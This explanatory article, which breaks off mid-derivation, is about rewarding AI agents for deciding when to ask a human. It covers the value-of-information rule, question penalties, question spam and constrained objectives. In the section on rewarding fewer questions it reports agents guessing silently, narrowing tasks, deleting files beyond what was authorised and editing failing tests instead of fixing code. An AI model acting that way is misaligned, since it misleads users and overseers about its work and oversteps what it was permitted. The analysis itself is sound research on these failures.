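# Constrained objectives for agents that decide when to ask a human for input

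## When a question is worth asking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that can change things in the world, such as an email account, a file system or a payment form. At most steps, it can act on its own judgement or stop to ask the person it works for. One way to govern that choice is a constrained objective, which is a goal the agent pursues within limits on other quantities. Here the goal is to ask few questions, and the limits concern the quality of the work, the risk of severe harm, and what the person has authorised.

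Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In its example, an agent files expenses from a business trip. It transcribes each photo of a receipt, identifies the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, but the agent does not know what the cap is. It might ask whether it should fetch the expense rules from the company's shared drive. It could also guess, or open the drive without asking.

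An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. Developers mostly train this rule instead of writing it by hand. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. (A cost or a loss is a reward with the sign reversed.) To produce well-timed questions, the reward has to reflect two opposite mistakes: over-asking, which is asking when the answer is not worth the interruption, and under-asking, which is failing to ask when it is. Under-asking can ruin the work of an otherwise capable agent. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), frontier models of early 2026 passed 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

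### Three reasons to ask

An agent that stops may lack information, authority or ability.

The most familiar reason to ask a question is missing information. For example, a user may ask the agent to send final_report.pdf when two files have that name. Asking "Which of the two do you mean?" is a clarifying question because it seeks a fact about what the user wants. Many such gaps need no question because the agent can find the information itself. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets a standard for handling them: before the user loses the chance to object, the agent must have verified each assumption behind an action, had the user settle it, or told the user about it while the action can still be undone. An agent that cancels one of two matching reservations meets this standard if it mentions the other one while the cancellation can still be reversed.

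An agent can know every relevant fact and still lack the authority to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios, includes the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent that moves an automatically created thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, has interpreted the instruction reasonably. The instruction does not clearly authorise permanent deletion, so "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, whether or not the agent knows what the user would prefer. Requests for permission are easily confused with requests for information. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a checking layer for customer-service agents, points out that a customer who gives a reason for a cancellation has not necessarily authorised it.

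An agent lacks ability when it knows the goal and is allowed to pursue it but cannot reach it alone. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, imagine a household robot that has to find a newly bought rice cooker and does not know how to proceed. It can ask where it is, request a better description of the goal, or request an easier subtask that brings it closer. In simulated houses the agent had never seen, such requests raised its success rate up to sevenfold. A coding agent can likewise get stuck and hand over to an engineer. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a useful handover states what is blocking the work, how far the agent has got, what help it needs, and what will show that work can resume. The agents in that study nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of their reports described their progress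 incompletely.

All three reasons occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified why the coding agent Claude Code stopped itself, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to obtain credentials or access (12%), and to get approval for an action (11%). Claude did the classification, the data come from one product, and the categories do not map neatly onto the three reasons. For example, a person who hands over a password supplies the ability to log in and, usually, the authority to do so.

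People also find it hard to tell apart the reasons an agent should hold back. Pochampally's three annotators agreed less about the reason than about whether the agent should act (0.44 against 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The distinction still matters because it affects whether a simple reply resolves the agent's question. A plain "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but it worked far less reliably when the agent had asked for permission and facts together.

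### The one-step rule

Suppose an agent is about to act. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the question cost: the time, attention and delay that one question imposes on the human. Going ahead has an expected cost of p × L, because the loss arrives with probability p and there is no loss otherwise. Asking costs c for certain and, if the answer removes the error, nothing more. So the agent should ask when

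p × L > c

or, after dividing both sides by L, when p exceeds c/L. With a question cost of 1, a mistake that costs 5 justifies a question once its probability passes 20%. A mistake that costs 1,000 justifies one at anything above 0.1%. A 10% doubt is therefore too small to bother anyone with in the first case and a hundred times larger than it needs to be in the second.

Suppose an office agent has 100 tasks, and one unit of cost is a minute of its user's time. Eighty tasks are routine, such as filing a receipt. Fifteen are ambiguous, such as booking a flight for someone who has not said when they want to leave. Five are dangerous, such as wiping a drive, where a mistake would lose the user about two working days.

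| Kind of task | Number | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss per task | Total if the agent never asks | Total if it always asks | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 2% | 5 | 0.1 | 8 | 80 | 8 (no questions) |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 60 | 15 | 15 (15 questions) |
| Dangerous | 5 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 5 | 5 (5 questions) |
| All | 100 | | | | **568** | **100** | **28 (20 questions)** |

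An agent that follows the rule asks 20 questions and accepts the small risk on the routine tasks, for a total loss of 28. The loss is 568 if the agent never asks and 100 if it always asks. The five dangerous tasks account for 500 of the 568, although together they produce only half an error on average.

A common alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, this agent would ask only about the ambiguous tasks, and the total would be 523. Raising the threshold to 95% gives the same answer as the rule, but only by luck. If the chance of error on a dangerous task were 1% instead of 10%, the expected loss would be 10 and the question would still be worth asking, but any threshold high enough to make the agent ask about those tasks would also make it ask about every routine one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to thresholds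 on similar grounds in *Value of Information*. They base the decision on the ambiguity of the request, the severity of a wrong action and the load on the user, which correspond to p, L and c.

The loss L depends on what happens after the mistake. If the user would notice a wrong booking and could correct it for 2 units, the expected loss on an ambiguous task falls from 4 to 0.8. That is less than the penalty for asking a question, so the agent should book first and accept correction. The total for the 100 tasks then drops to 25, with the agent asking five questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When the penalty for corrections was small, the agent often calculated that asking had no benefit. On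 a household planning benchmark without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. A language model played the user in these tests.

### What an answer can change

The one-step rule is a special case of the value of information from decision theory. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes this value as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing, and credits early versions to Schlaifer in 1959 and to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) stressed that the value arises from probabilities and economic stakes together. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's mid-task questions,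 where the agent accepts interruption and delay to reduce uncertainty before it acts.

The calculation, in the form that Dong and colleagues use, has three steps. The agent first works out V(now), the expected utility of the best action on its present beliefs. Then, for each answer y that the person might give, it imagines updating its beliefs and works out V(after y), the expected utility of whatever action would then be best. Finally it averages over the answers and subtracts:

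value of the question = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

The agent asks if the expected V(after y) minus V(now) exceeds the question cost. For an ambiguous task in the example, V(now) is −4 and V(after y) is 0 whatever the answer, so the question is worth 4, which again equals p × L.

Setting aside the burden of asking, an accurate answer can never have negative value, because the agent can ignore it. It has zero value when the same action would be best whatever the answer. For example, asking a traveller "window or aisle?" is pointless if only middle seats remain. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, an explainer on scientific data, gives the example of a costly system for predicting asteroid impacts. The forecast may be accurate and the stakes enormous, but it brings little benefit if nobody can do anything about the asteroid.

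A permission request can be worth making even when the answer would barely change the agent's beliefs. An agent may be almost certain that the user wants a thumbnail permanently deleted, but it still needs a "yes" before it may delete it. A question is therefore worthless only if its answer could change neither the agent's action nor its authority to act. An agent that treated authority like any other uncertainty would skip the request whenever it was confident enough, which is a reason to treat permission as a hard limit.

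Uncertainty by itself is a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. Information gain, a popular measure for choosing questions, is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, in bits. Learning whether the agent is about to make a mistake provides 0.97 bits on an ambiguous task and 0.47 bits on a dangerous one, so information gain ranks the ambiguous tasks first. If the user would answer only five questions, asking about the ambiguous tasks would leave a total loss of 553, compared with 73 for asking about the dangerous ones.

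Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, got useful results from a measure that ignores stakes. They rewarded a small model for asking questions whose answers raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. Paired with five different agents on simulated customer-service tasks, the model raised success by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps. But the benchmark scores each task as a success or a failure and counts every failure the same, so it could not reveal problems caused by ignoring stakes.

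### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats acting, asking the user and doing nothing as options to be compared by expected utility. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program may take the next step. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

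Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. Its expected utility is

p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

where p is now the probability that the user wants the service. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the program should pick whichever line is highest. Suppose acting is worth 1 if wanted and 0 if not, asking 0.8 and 0.5, and doing nothing 0.3 and 0.7. Then doing nothing is best below about 29%, acting is best above about 71%, and asking wins in between. The two crossing points are all the program needs at run time.

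The range in which asking is best also depends on circumstances. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and so does an unwanted question. If the utility of an unwanted question falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the range shrinks to between 44% and 60%. The one-step rule leaves out inaction because its agent already has a job to do, but leaving a dangerous step undone may be a sensible third option.

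### What the rule assumes

The arithmetic above assumes the probabilities are known, but a real agent has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of low-stakes guessing games and high-stakes medical diagnoses, using probabilities estimated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best hand-tuned alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, the method would do at least as well on average as never asking, so unless chance explains the gap, the model overestimated the value of its questions. The study also found that the models' confidence was less accurate for diagnoses, which carried ten times the stakes, than for guessing animals.

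The losses also have to be known. LookOut let users set their own utilities, or simply the two thresholds, which was practical for a single calendar service. An agent with access to someone's files and accounts can make mistakes to which nobody has assigned a loss. Setting a loss too low can also do more harm than setting it too high. If a developer sets the loss from a routine mistake at 100 instead of 5, the agent asks about everything and the total loss rises from 28 to 100. If the developer sets the loss from a dangerous mistake at 5 instead of 1,000, the agent stops asking about the dangerous tasks and the true total loss rises to 523.

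The rule also assumes that the human is available immediately, always answers correctly, and doesn't tire of repeated questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) drops part of this assumption by having several tasks share one person's limited attention, so a question about one task leaves less capacity to help with the others. *CAPTURE* (2026) accounts for wrong answers. In a simple model where every mistake carries a penalty of 1, it proves that an agent should ask only when its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the human's answer is wrong.

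## What goes wrong when only fewer questions are rewarded

A developer might reward an agent only for asking fewer questions because the number can be read from the agent's logs, whereas the chance of a mistake and the loss from it have to be estimated. The case against this reward has three premises: an agent can cut its questions in good ways and bad ways, a question count does not distinguish between them, and the bad ways are often easier to learn. If all three hold, training on the count strengthens the bad ways along with the good, and often strengthens the bad ways first.

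### Ways to ask less

Sometimes an agent asks less because it has become better at its job, for example by looking up the answer, using what the user said earlier, or asking one precise question instead of three vague ones. The clarifying model that Deng and colleagues trained went from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3 as its questions became more informative. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar gain in software engineering, where a small specialised model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

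An agent can also ask less by guessing, for example by sending one of two files named final_report.pdf. It can make a silent assumption, a guess it never reports to the user. It can narrow the task to the parts that raise no doubts, or act without the authority it should have requested. The failure records in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* contain several examples. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges in a database, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that did not exist, according to the documentation it had. Some agents edited failing tests instead of fixing the code. The benchmark did not penalize questions in these runs, so the examples show that current models readily behave this way without a penalty, but not whether a penalty would make such behaviour more common.

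Counting questions treats useful and needless ones alike. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two shopping agents that each ask one question. One asks the user to confirm which order they mean when they have only one order. The other proposes a replacement product, which only the user can approve. The paper's measure of user effort adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort. Across eight models, how often a model asked did not predict how much its questions improved its work.

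The third premise, that guessing is easier to learn than inference, holds because training strengthens behaviour that already appears in the agent's attempts. An agent can guess from the first attempt by skipping the question and carrying on, and it avoids the penalty every time it does so. To infer what the user wants, it has to learn where to look and how to interpret what it finds, and its early efforts will often fail.

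The evidence for this premise comes from related problems. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a search agent for medical questions, added a small reward for well-formatted answers to the reward for correct ones. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated with no clear upward trend. Both improved once the format reward applied only to correct answers.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a closer parallel, because written reasoning, like a question, takes time but improves later steps. The developers penalised the length of a model's reasoning before it wrote a query. The penalty looked successful early in training, when median reasoning fell to 6 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the quality score reached 72.8%. With more training, the share of outputs containing any reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%. Quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly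 below its starting value of 65.5%, and serious failures rose from 8.5% to 10.5%.

### What task reward catches and what it misses

Few developers would reward only a low question count. An agent normally also earns a reward for completing the task, so bad guesses should lose it more reward than it gains by not asking. This holds when the grader, the program or person that scores each attempt, penalizes every failure in proportion to the harm it causes. In the office example, guessing on an ambiguous task is worse on average than asking a question, so accurate grading would teach the agent to ask.

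Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the objection in *Ask or Answer*. They trained a dialogue agent to correct health misinformation, and it could first ask users about their concerns. Language models played the users and scored the corrections from 0 to 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, which grew as the conversation went on, the agent averaged 3.56 turns and a quality of 0.72. With a penalty five times as high, it averaged 3.00 turns and a quality of 0.71. The agent kept asking questions because its reward included the quality of the final correction, and a poor correction always lowered the score. The researchers did not test heavier penalties, and their experiment had no rare disasters that the grader could miss.

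Lucky guesses weaken the protection that task reward gives. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* points out that on most benchmarks, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asked. Wrong guesses still lower the average over many attempts, so the problem arises mainly when guesses are right more often in training than in use. Suppose that 95% of the simulated travellers in training want the same morning flight, but only 60% of real travellers do. In training, a guess has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent learns not to ask. In use, the expected loss per guess is 4, and the total for the 15 ambiguous tasks is 60 instead of 15.

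Rare, severe losses are a more serious problem. Suppose that the office agent trains on disposable test machines, where a wiped drive counts as one more failed task, and the grader records a loss of 5 instead of 1,000. With a 10% chance of error, a dangerous task then appears to cost 0.5 on average, less than a question, so the agent learns to ask only about the 15 ambiguous tasks:

| What the agent asks about | Questions | Total loss on the grader's figures | True total loss |
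|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and dangerous tasks | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Ambiguous tasks only | 15 | 25.5 | 523 |

The second policy is a small improvement by the grader's figures, but its actual expected loss from errors is 508 (8 from the routine tasks and 500 from the dangerous ones), and the 15 questions bring the total to 523. The task reward favours this worse policy because skipping five questions removes 5 units of loss, while the extra errors appear to add only 2.5.

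The grader does not need an exact figure to avoid this mistake. At a 10% chance of error, any recorded loss above 10 makes the question worthwhile. At a 1% chance, the loss has to exceed 100, which common training methods may not allow. For instance, *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. With this limit, no error can reduce the reward by more than the full value of one task.

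Even a grader with the right figure may rarely need to use it. If the agent never asks about the five dangerous tasks, there is still a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that all five go well, so in most batches of 100 tasks the reckless agent scores five units higher than the careful one. Its average over many batches is far worse, but a short training run may contain too few disasters to show that.

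An agent may exceed its authority without leaving any trace in the result. If a user authorises only a clean-up of a Downloads folder, an agent that permanently deletes files leaves the folder just as tidy as one that asked first. If the grader checks only the folder, every permission request is penalised and earns nothing, and more training data will not change that. The grader needs separate evidence of what the user authorised, which is one reason to impose permission as a constraint instead of relying on the reward to protect it. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving compulsory exchanges, such as identity checks and confirmations required by company policy, out of their question count. This works in customer service because the company has written down which confirmations it requires, but a general office agent has no such list for most of what it does.

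### Experiments with rewards, penalties and caps

An agent trained only on task reward may not learn to ask questions, even when asking carries no penalty. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer queries about financial tables. Some queries were ambiguous, such as a request for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous queries. When also rewarded for asking about ambiguous queries and for asking informative questions, it asked on 87.3%, and its answer score rose from 0.683 to 0.795.

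Asking more questions would therefore have raised the reward that the first model was trained on, but the model did not learn to ask more. This is probably because it never asked anything before reinforcement learning began, so there were few questions to reinforce. Each figure comes from a single training run with a simulated user.

Timing also matters, because the benefit of a question often comes several steps later. Song and colleagues tried a version of their reward that measured only the improvement in the user's next response. Conversations shortened from 3.56 turns to 2.00, quality fell from 0.72 to 0.60, and the rate of factual errors doubled from 6% to 12%. This happened because the reward left out most of the benefit of asking, even though the penalty for a question had not increased.

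Sun and colleagues ran the closest test of a penalty on questions. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on vaguely worded software and research tasks, with a simulated user who could supply the missing details. The reward included a penalty for questions that the user could not answer or could answer only with extra work. In one comparison, a penalty on such questions cut the average number of questions from 4.65 to 0.81, and the number of good questions from 2.39 to 0.72.

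This penalty largely worked as intended, raising the share of good questions from about half to nearly nine in ten. But the number of good questions also fell by about 70%, even though the penalty applied only to bad ones. Some of the lost questions may have been unnecessary, so the result doesn't prove that the agent failed to ask when it should have. A penalty on every question would give the agent even less reason to ask good ones.

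People do not necessarily want the agent that asks least. Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with their trained agent, with GPT-5 or with the original untrained model. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They often complained that the other two asked too few. Ranking the agents by fewest questions would have put the trained agent last. It also had faults, including questions that some participants found excessive or generic.

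Capping the number of questions has had more mixed results. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained agents that act through a body, such as a robot's, and penalised only the questions beyond a fixed allowance. The tightest allowance equalled the minimum number of questions that the task required, and the loosest allowed four more. Agents succeeded more often with larger allowances. The tightest limit would not have hurt an agent that asked only necessary questions, but a real agent sometimes wastes a question and then has none left for something it needs to know.

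Zhang and colleagues capped eight finished models at one, two or three questions per customer-service task. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84. The capped models kept 86–94% of their task reward, but models earned much of that reward without asking anything. Caps of one, two and three questions preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the additional reward that came from asking.

A language model's average rating of the questions' value rose from 63.5 to 69.4 out of 100. The models tended to drop their weaker questions first, which counts against the idea that any pressure to ask less leads to reckless guessing. However, a cap on a trained model is milder than a training penalty, because it blocks some questions without changing the model's tendency to ask.

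Instructions can also discourage an agent from asking. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools on tasks with missing information and found that some of the tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code. With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex asked 0.5 questions per attempt and passed 7% of the tasks. When its instructions warned that it would fail unless it asked, it asked 4.7 questions per attempt and passed 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code hardly responded to the same warning and passed only 12% of the tasks. It improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code, but that rule would cause many needless questions in ordinary work.

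These experiments found that task reward can leave an agent asking too few questions, and that penalties and caps remove useful questions along with useless ones. None of them rewarded an agent only for asking few questions and then recorded what it did instead of asking. The claim that guessing is easier to learn than inference is based on how training works and on the analogies with formatting and reasoning length. The claims about rare disasters and breaches of authority are based on arithmetic and logic, since the graders scored neither.

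### Question spam

Rewarding questions leads to the opposite failure, question spam. An agent that earns credit for each useful question and loses nothing for a useless one does best by asking about everything.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) measured the same effect with software tools in place of people. A chemistry agent was rewarded for making the tool calls that a problem required and was not penalized for extra ones. It made 98% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per problem when 3.15 were enough, and about half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of attempts, it reached its call limit without giving an answer. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were necessary, the agent made almost exactly the right number.

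*Abstain-R1* (2026) found a related problem in training a model to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model did best on unanswerable ones, but it refused many questions it could have answered, and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply.

An agent can also ask too many questions in a single message. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) calls this the "shotgun effect", where a model packs several questions into one turn to raise the chance that one of them earns a reward. To prevent this, one part of the study's reward gave full marks for a turn with exactly one question, half marks for two, and nothing for more. A limit on the number of messages would not prevent the shotgun effect and might even encourage it.

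Not penalizing questions can do harm even when asking earns no reward. When Song and colleagues set the question cost to zero, conversations lengthened to 5.83 turns and quality fell to 0.51, below the 0.57 that the same base model achieved by responding immediately without questions. Sun and colleagues likewise found that, without a reward for good interaction, their agent increasingly asked questions that the user could not easily answer as training went on.

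Task reward alone produced too few questions in Li and colleagues' work and too many poor ones in Sun and colleagues', probably because the models started out differently. The first model never asked questions before this training. The second already asked in about half of its vaguely worded tasks, and training made it ask more often but not more selectively.

Training a model that asks too little to ask more can also make it ask too much. Li and colleagues added rewards that made their model ask about ambiguous queries, but the share of clear queries it asked about also rose, from 3.5% to 26%. Only about 16% of queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of the model's questions would be about queries that needed no clarification.

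### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* measures both failures. Its developers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, took 150 software engineering tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. Annotators then gave each task three to five "blockers", facts that they removed, made ambiguous or contradicted. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers.

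The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing fact if the question targets one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Reviewers rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as three retries, so lucky guesses are rare. Without the simulated human, the reference models passed at most 5% of tasks.

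Agents discover many blockers only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most blockers.

The benchmark scores questions with two fractions and a combination of them:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

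recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low precision suggests over-asking, and low recall suggests under-asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of its 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%. One that asked a single relevant question and guessed at the other four blockers would have perfect precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

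Ask-F1 gives every blocker equal weight. An agent that asks four perfect questions and misses the fifth blocker scores 89%, whether the missing fact concerns a column heading or the drive it is about to wipe. This matters little in HiL-Bench, where any unresolved blocker ruins the task, but it would matter in an office. All the blockers are gaps in information, so Ask-F1 also does not measure whether an agent asks for permission when it should.

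The spring 2026 results for the database tasks show how misleading a question count can be. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
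| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% | 35% |

The model that asked the fewest questions did worst. Three of the four models had almost the same precision, so they differed in how many of the gaps they asked about. Gemini asked the most questions but resolved no more blockers than Claude, and only about a third of its questions were relevant.

An analysis of more than 3,600 failed attempts found that each model family tended to fail in its own way. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and worked from false beliefs, whether or not they had someone to ask. Claude often noticed the gap but did not act on it, and sometimes submitted an answer after concluding that the task was impossible. Gemini's questions were often too broad to get a useful reply. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude that the GPT models need to learn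 to detect uncertainty, Claude to act on it, and Gemini to ask precisely. Penalizing every question teaches none of these skills.

Training can improve agents' questions and their pass rates when the reward distinguishes relevant questions from irrelevant ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reports that training a 32-billion-parameter open model this way raised its Ask-F1 on database tasks from 18% to 46% and its pass rate from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, reaching an Ask-F1 of 12%, which suggests that part of the skill is general. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, so the gain in the pass rate on database tasks amounts to about four tasks.

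The strongest models have since improved much further. On the benchmark's leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 79.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77.3% and Grok 4.7 passed 76.0%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaders now do about as well as the spring models did with complete information. Because a correct solution requires the answer to every blocker, they must be finding all the blockers in most tasks. The pass rate does not measure how many needless questions they ask.

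## Stating the trade-off as a constrained problem

To penalise questions sensibly, a developer needs to know how much weight to give a question relative to a mistake. Developers rarely know this, but they may be able to say how much loss they can tolerate or how many questions a user will put up with. A constrained problem starts from such a limit and derives the relative weight from it.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

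A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, which together with the current state determines the reward and the probability of each next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays, low losses and high throughput.

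Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form that, with one cost, amounts to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ξ

Here π is the policy, R(π) is the expected total reward when the agent follows it, C(π) is the expected total cost, and ξ is the limit. Each total is a sum over steps, in which a discount factor γ can give later steps less weight:

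R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) has the same form, with costs in place of rewards.

For an office agent, the state includes the instructions, the files it has read and the user's replies. An action is a tool call, a question or a decision to leave something alone. If each question has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0 and γ is 1, then C(π) is the expected number of questions. With γ at 0.99, a question after 100 steps would count as 0.37 of a question, so a discounted budget would restrict late questions less than early ones.

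The agent cannot observe the whole state, because the state includes what the user wants. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, therefore bases the agent's choices on its beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible state. The survey keeps the permission record outside those beliefs, so that a confident guess about the user's wishes never counts as consent.

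### A question budget or a quality floor

A developer can put the limit on either side of the trade-off. One version fixes a question budget and seeks the best work within it:

maximise the expected task result, subject to expected questions ≤ B

The other fixes a quality floor and a safety limit and seeks the fewest questions:

minimise expected questions, subject to expected loss ≤ b and probability of severe harm ≤ ε

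Tang and colleagues use the budget version, with separate budgets for interruptions, questions and privacy costs. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, for a system that answers questions from a large database of linked facts. The system maximises accuracy within budgets for edits to the working set of facts, steps taken and text read. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the floor version. A small model answers first and passes doubtful queries to a larger, more expensive one, and the aim is to minimise expected cost subject to a cap on errors. The larger model has the same role as the person an agent can ask, except that it doesn't get tired or annoyed.

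On a fixed set of tasks, the two versions describe the same trade-off. For the office agent's 100 tasks, the expected loss from errors alone is 568 if the agent never asks. Asking about a task reduces that loss by 100 if the task is dangerous, 4 if it is ambiguous, and 0.1 if it is routine. An agent that chooses its questions well therefore asks about the dangerous tasks first, which brings the loss down to 68 after five questions.

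Suppose the developer caps the expected loss at 50. The agent still has to remove 18 units of loss, which takes 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 questions about ambiguous tasks and brings the average total to 9.5 questions. If the developer instead caps the average number of questions at 9.5, the lowest achievable expected loss is 50.

The versions respond differently when the tasks change. Suppose that 15 more ambiguous tasks arrive. With a budget of 9.5 questions, the expected loss rises from 50 to 110. With a loss cap of 50, the number of questions rises from 9.5 to 24.5. A budget suits a setting where the person's attention is fixed, such as a supervisor who has an hour a day to answer questions from many agents. A loss cap suits work that has to meet a standard however hard the tasks are. It also fails more safely for an agent with access to someone's files and accounts, because the user notices extra questions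 immediately but may not notice extra mistakes until much later.

The agent can always meet a budget by asking nothing, but a floor may be impossible to meet. In the simplest case that Charalampakos and colleagues analyse, the larger model is always right, so passing it more queries can only reduce errors. When the larger model also makes mistakes, passing it more queries can increase errors, and there may be no policy that meets the cap. The same applies when the agent asks a person. If the user's answers left a 20% chance of error on each ambiguous task, the loss on those tasks would be at least 15 × 0.2 × 10 = 30 units, and a cap of 20 would be impossible to meet. Imposing both kinds of limit can also leave no solution. For example, no policy keeps the office agent's loss to 50 with only eight questions.

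### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price. Let Q(π) be the expected number of questions under a policy π, and Loss(π) the expected loss. The Lagrangian adds to the number of questions a charge for any loss above the cap:

L(π, λ) = Q(π) + λ × (Loss(π) − 50)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is a number of at least zero, measured here in questions per unit of loss. For a given λ, the agent looks for the policy that makes L as small as possible. The term −50λ is the same for every policy, so it can be ignored. What remains is a sum over tasks, and the agent can minimise it one task at a time. Asking about a task adds 1. Going ahead adds λ × p × L, where p is the chance of error and L the loss from it. So the agent should ask when

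p × L > 1/λ

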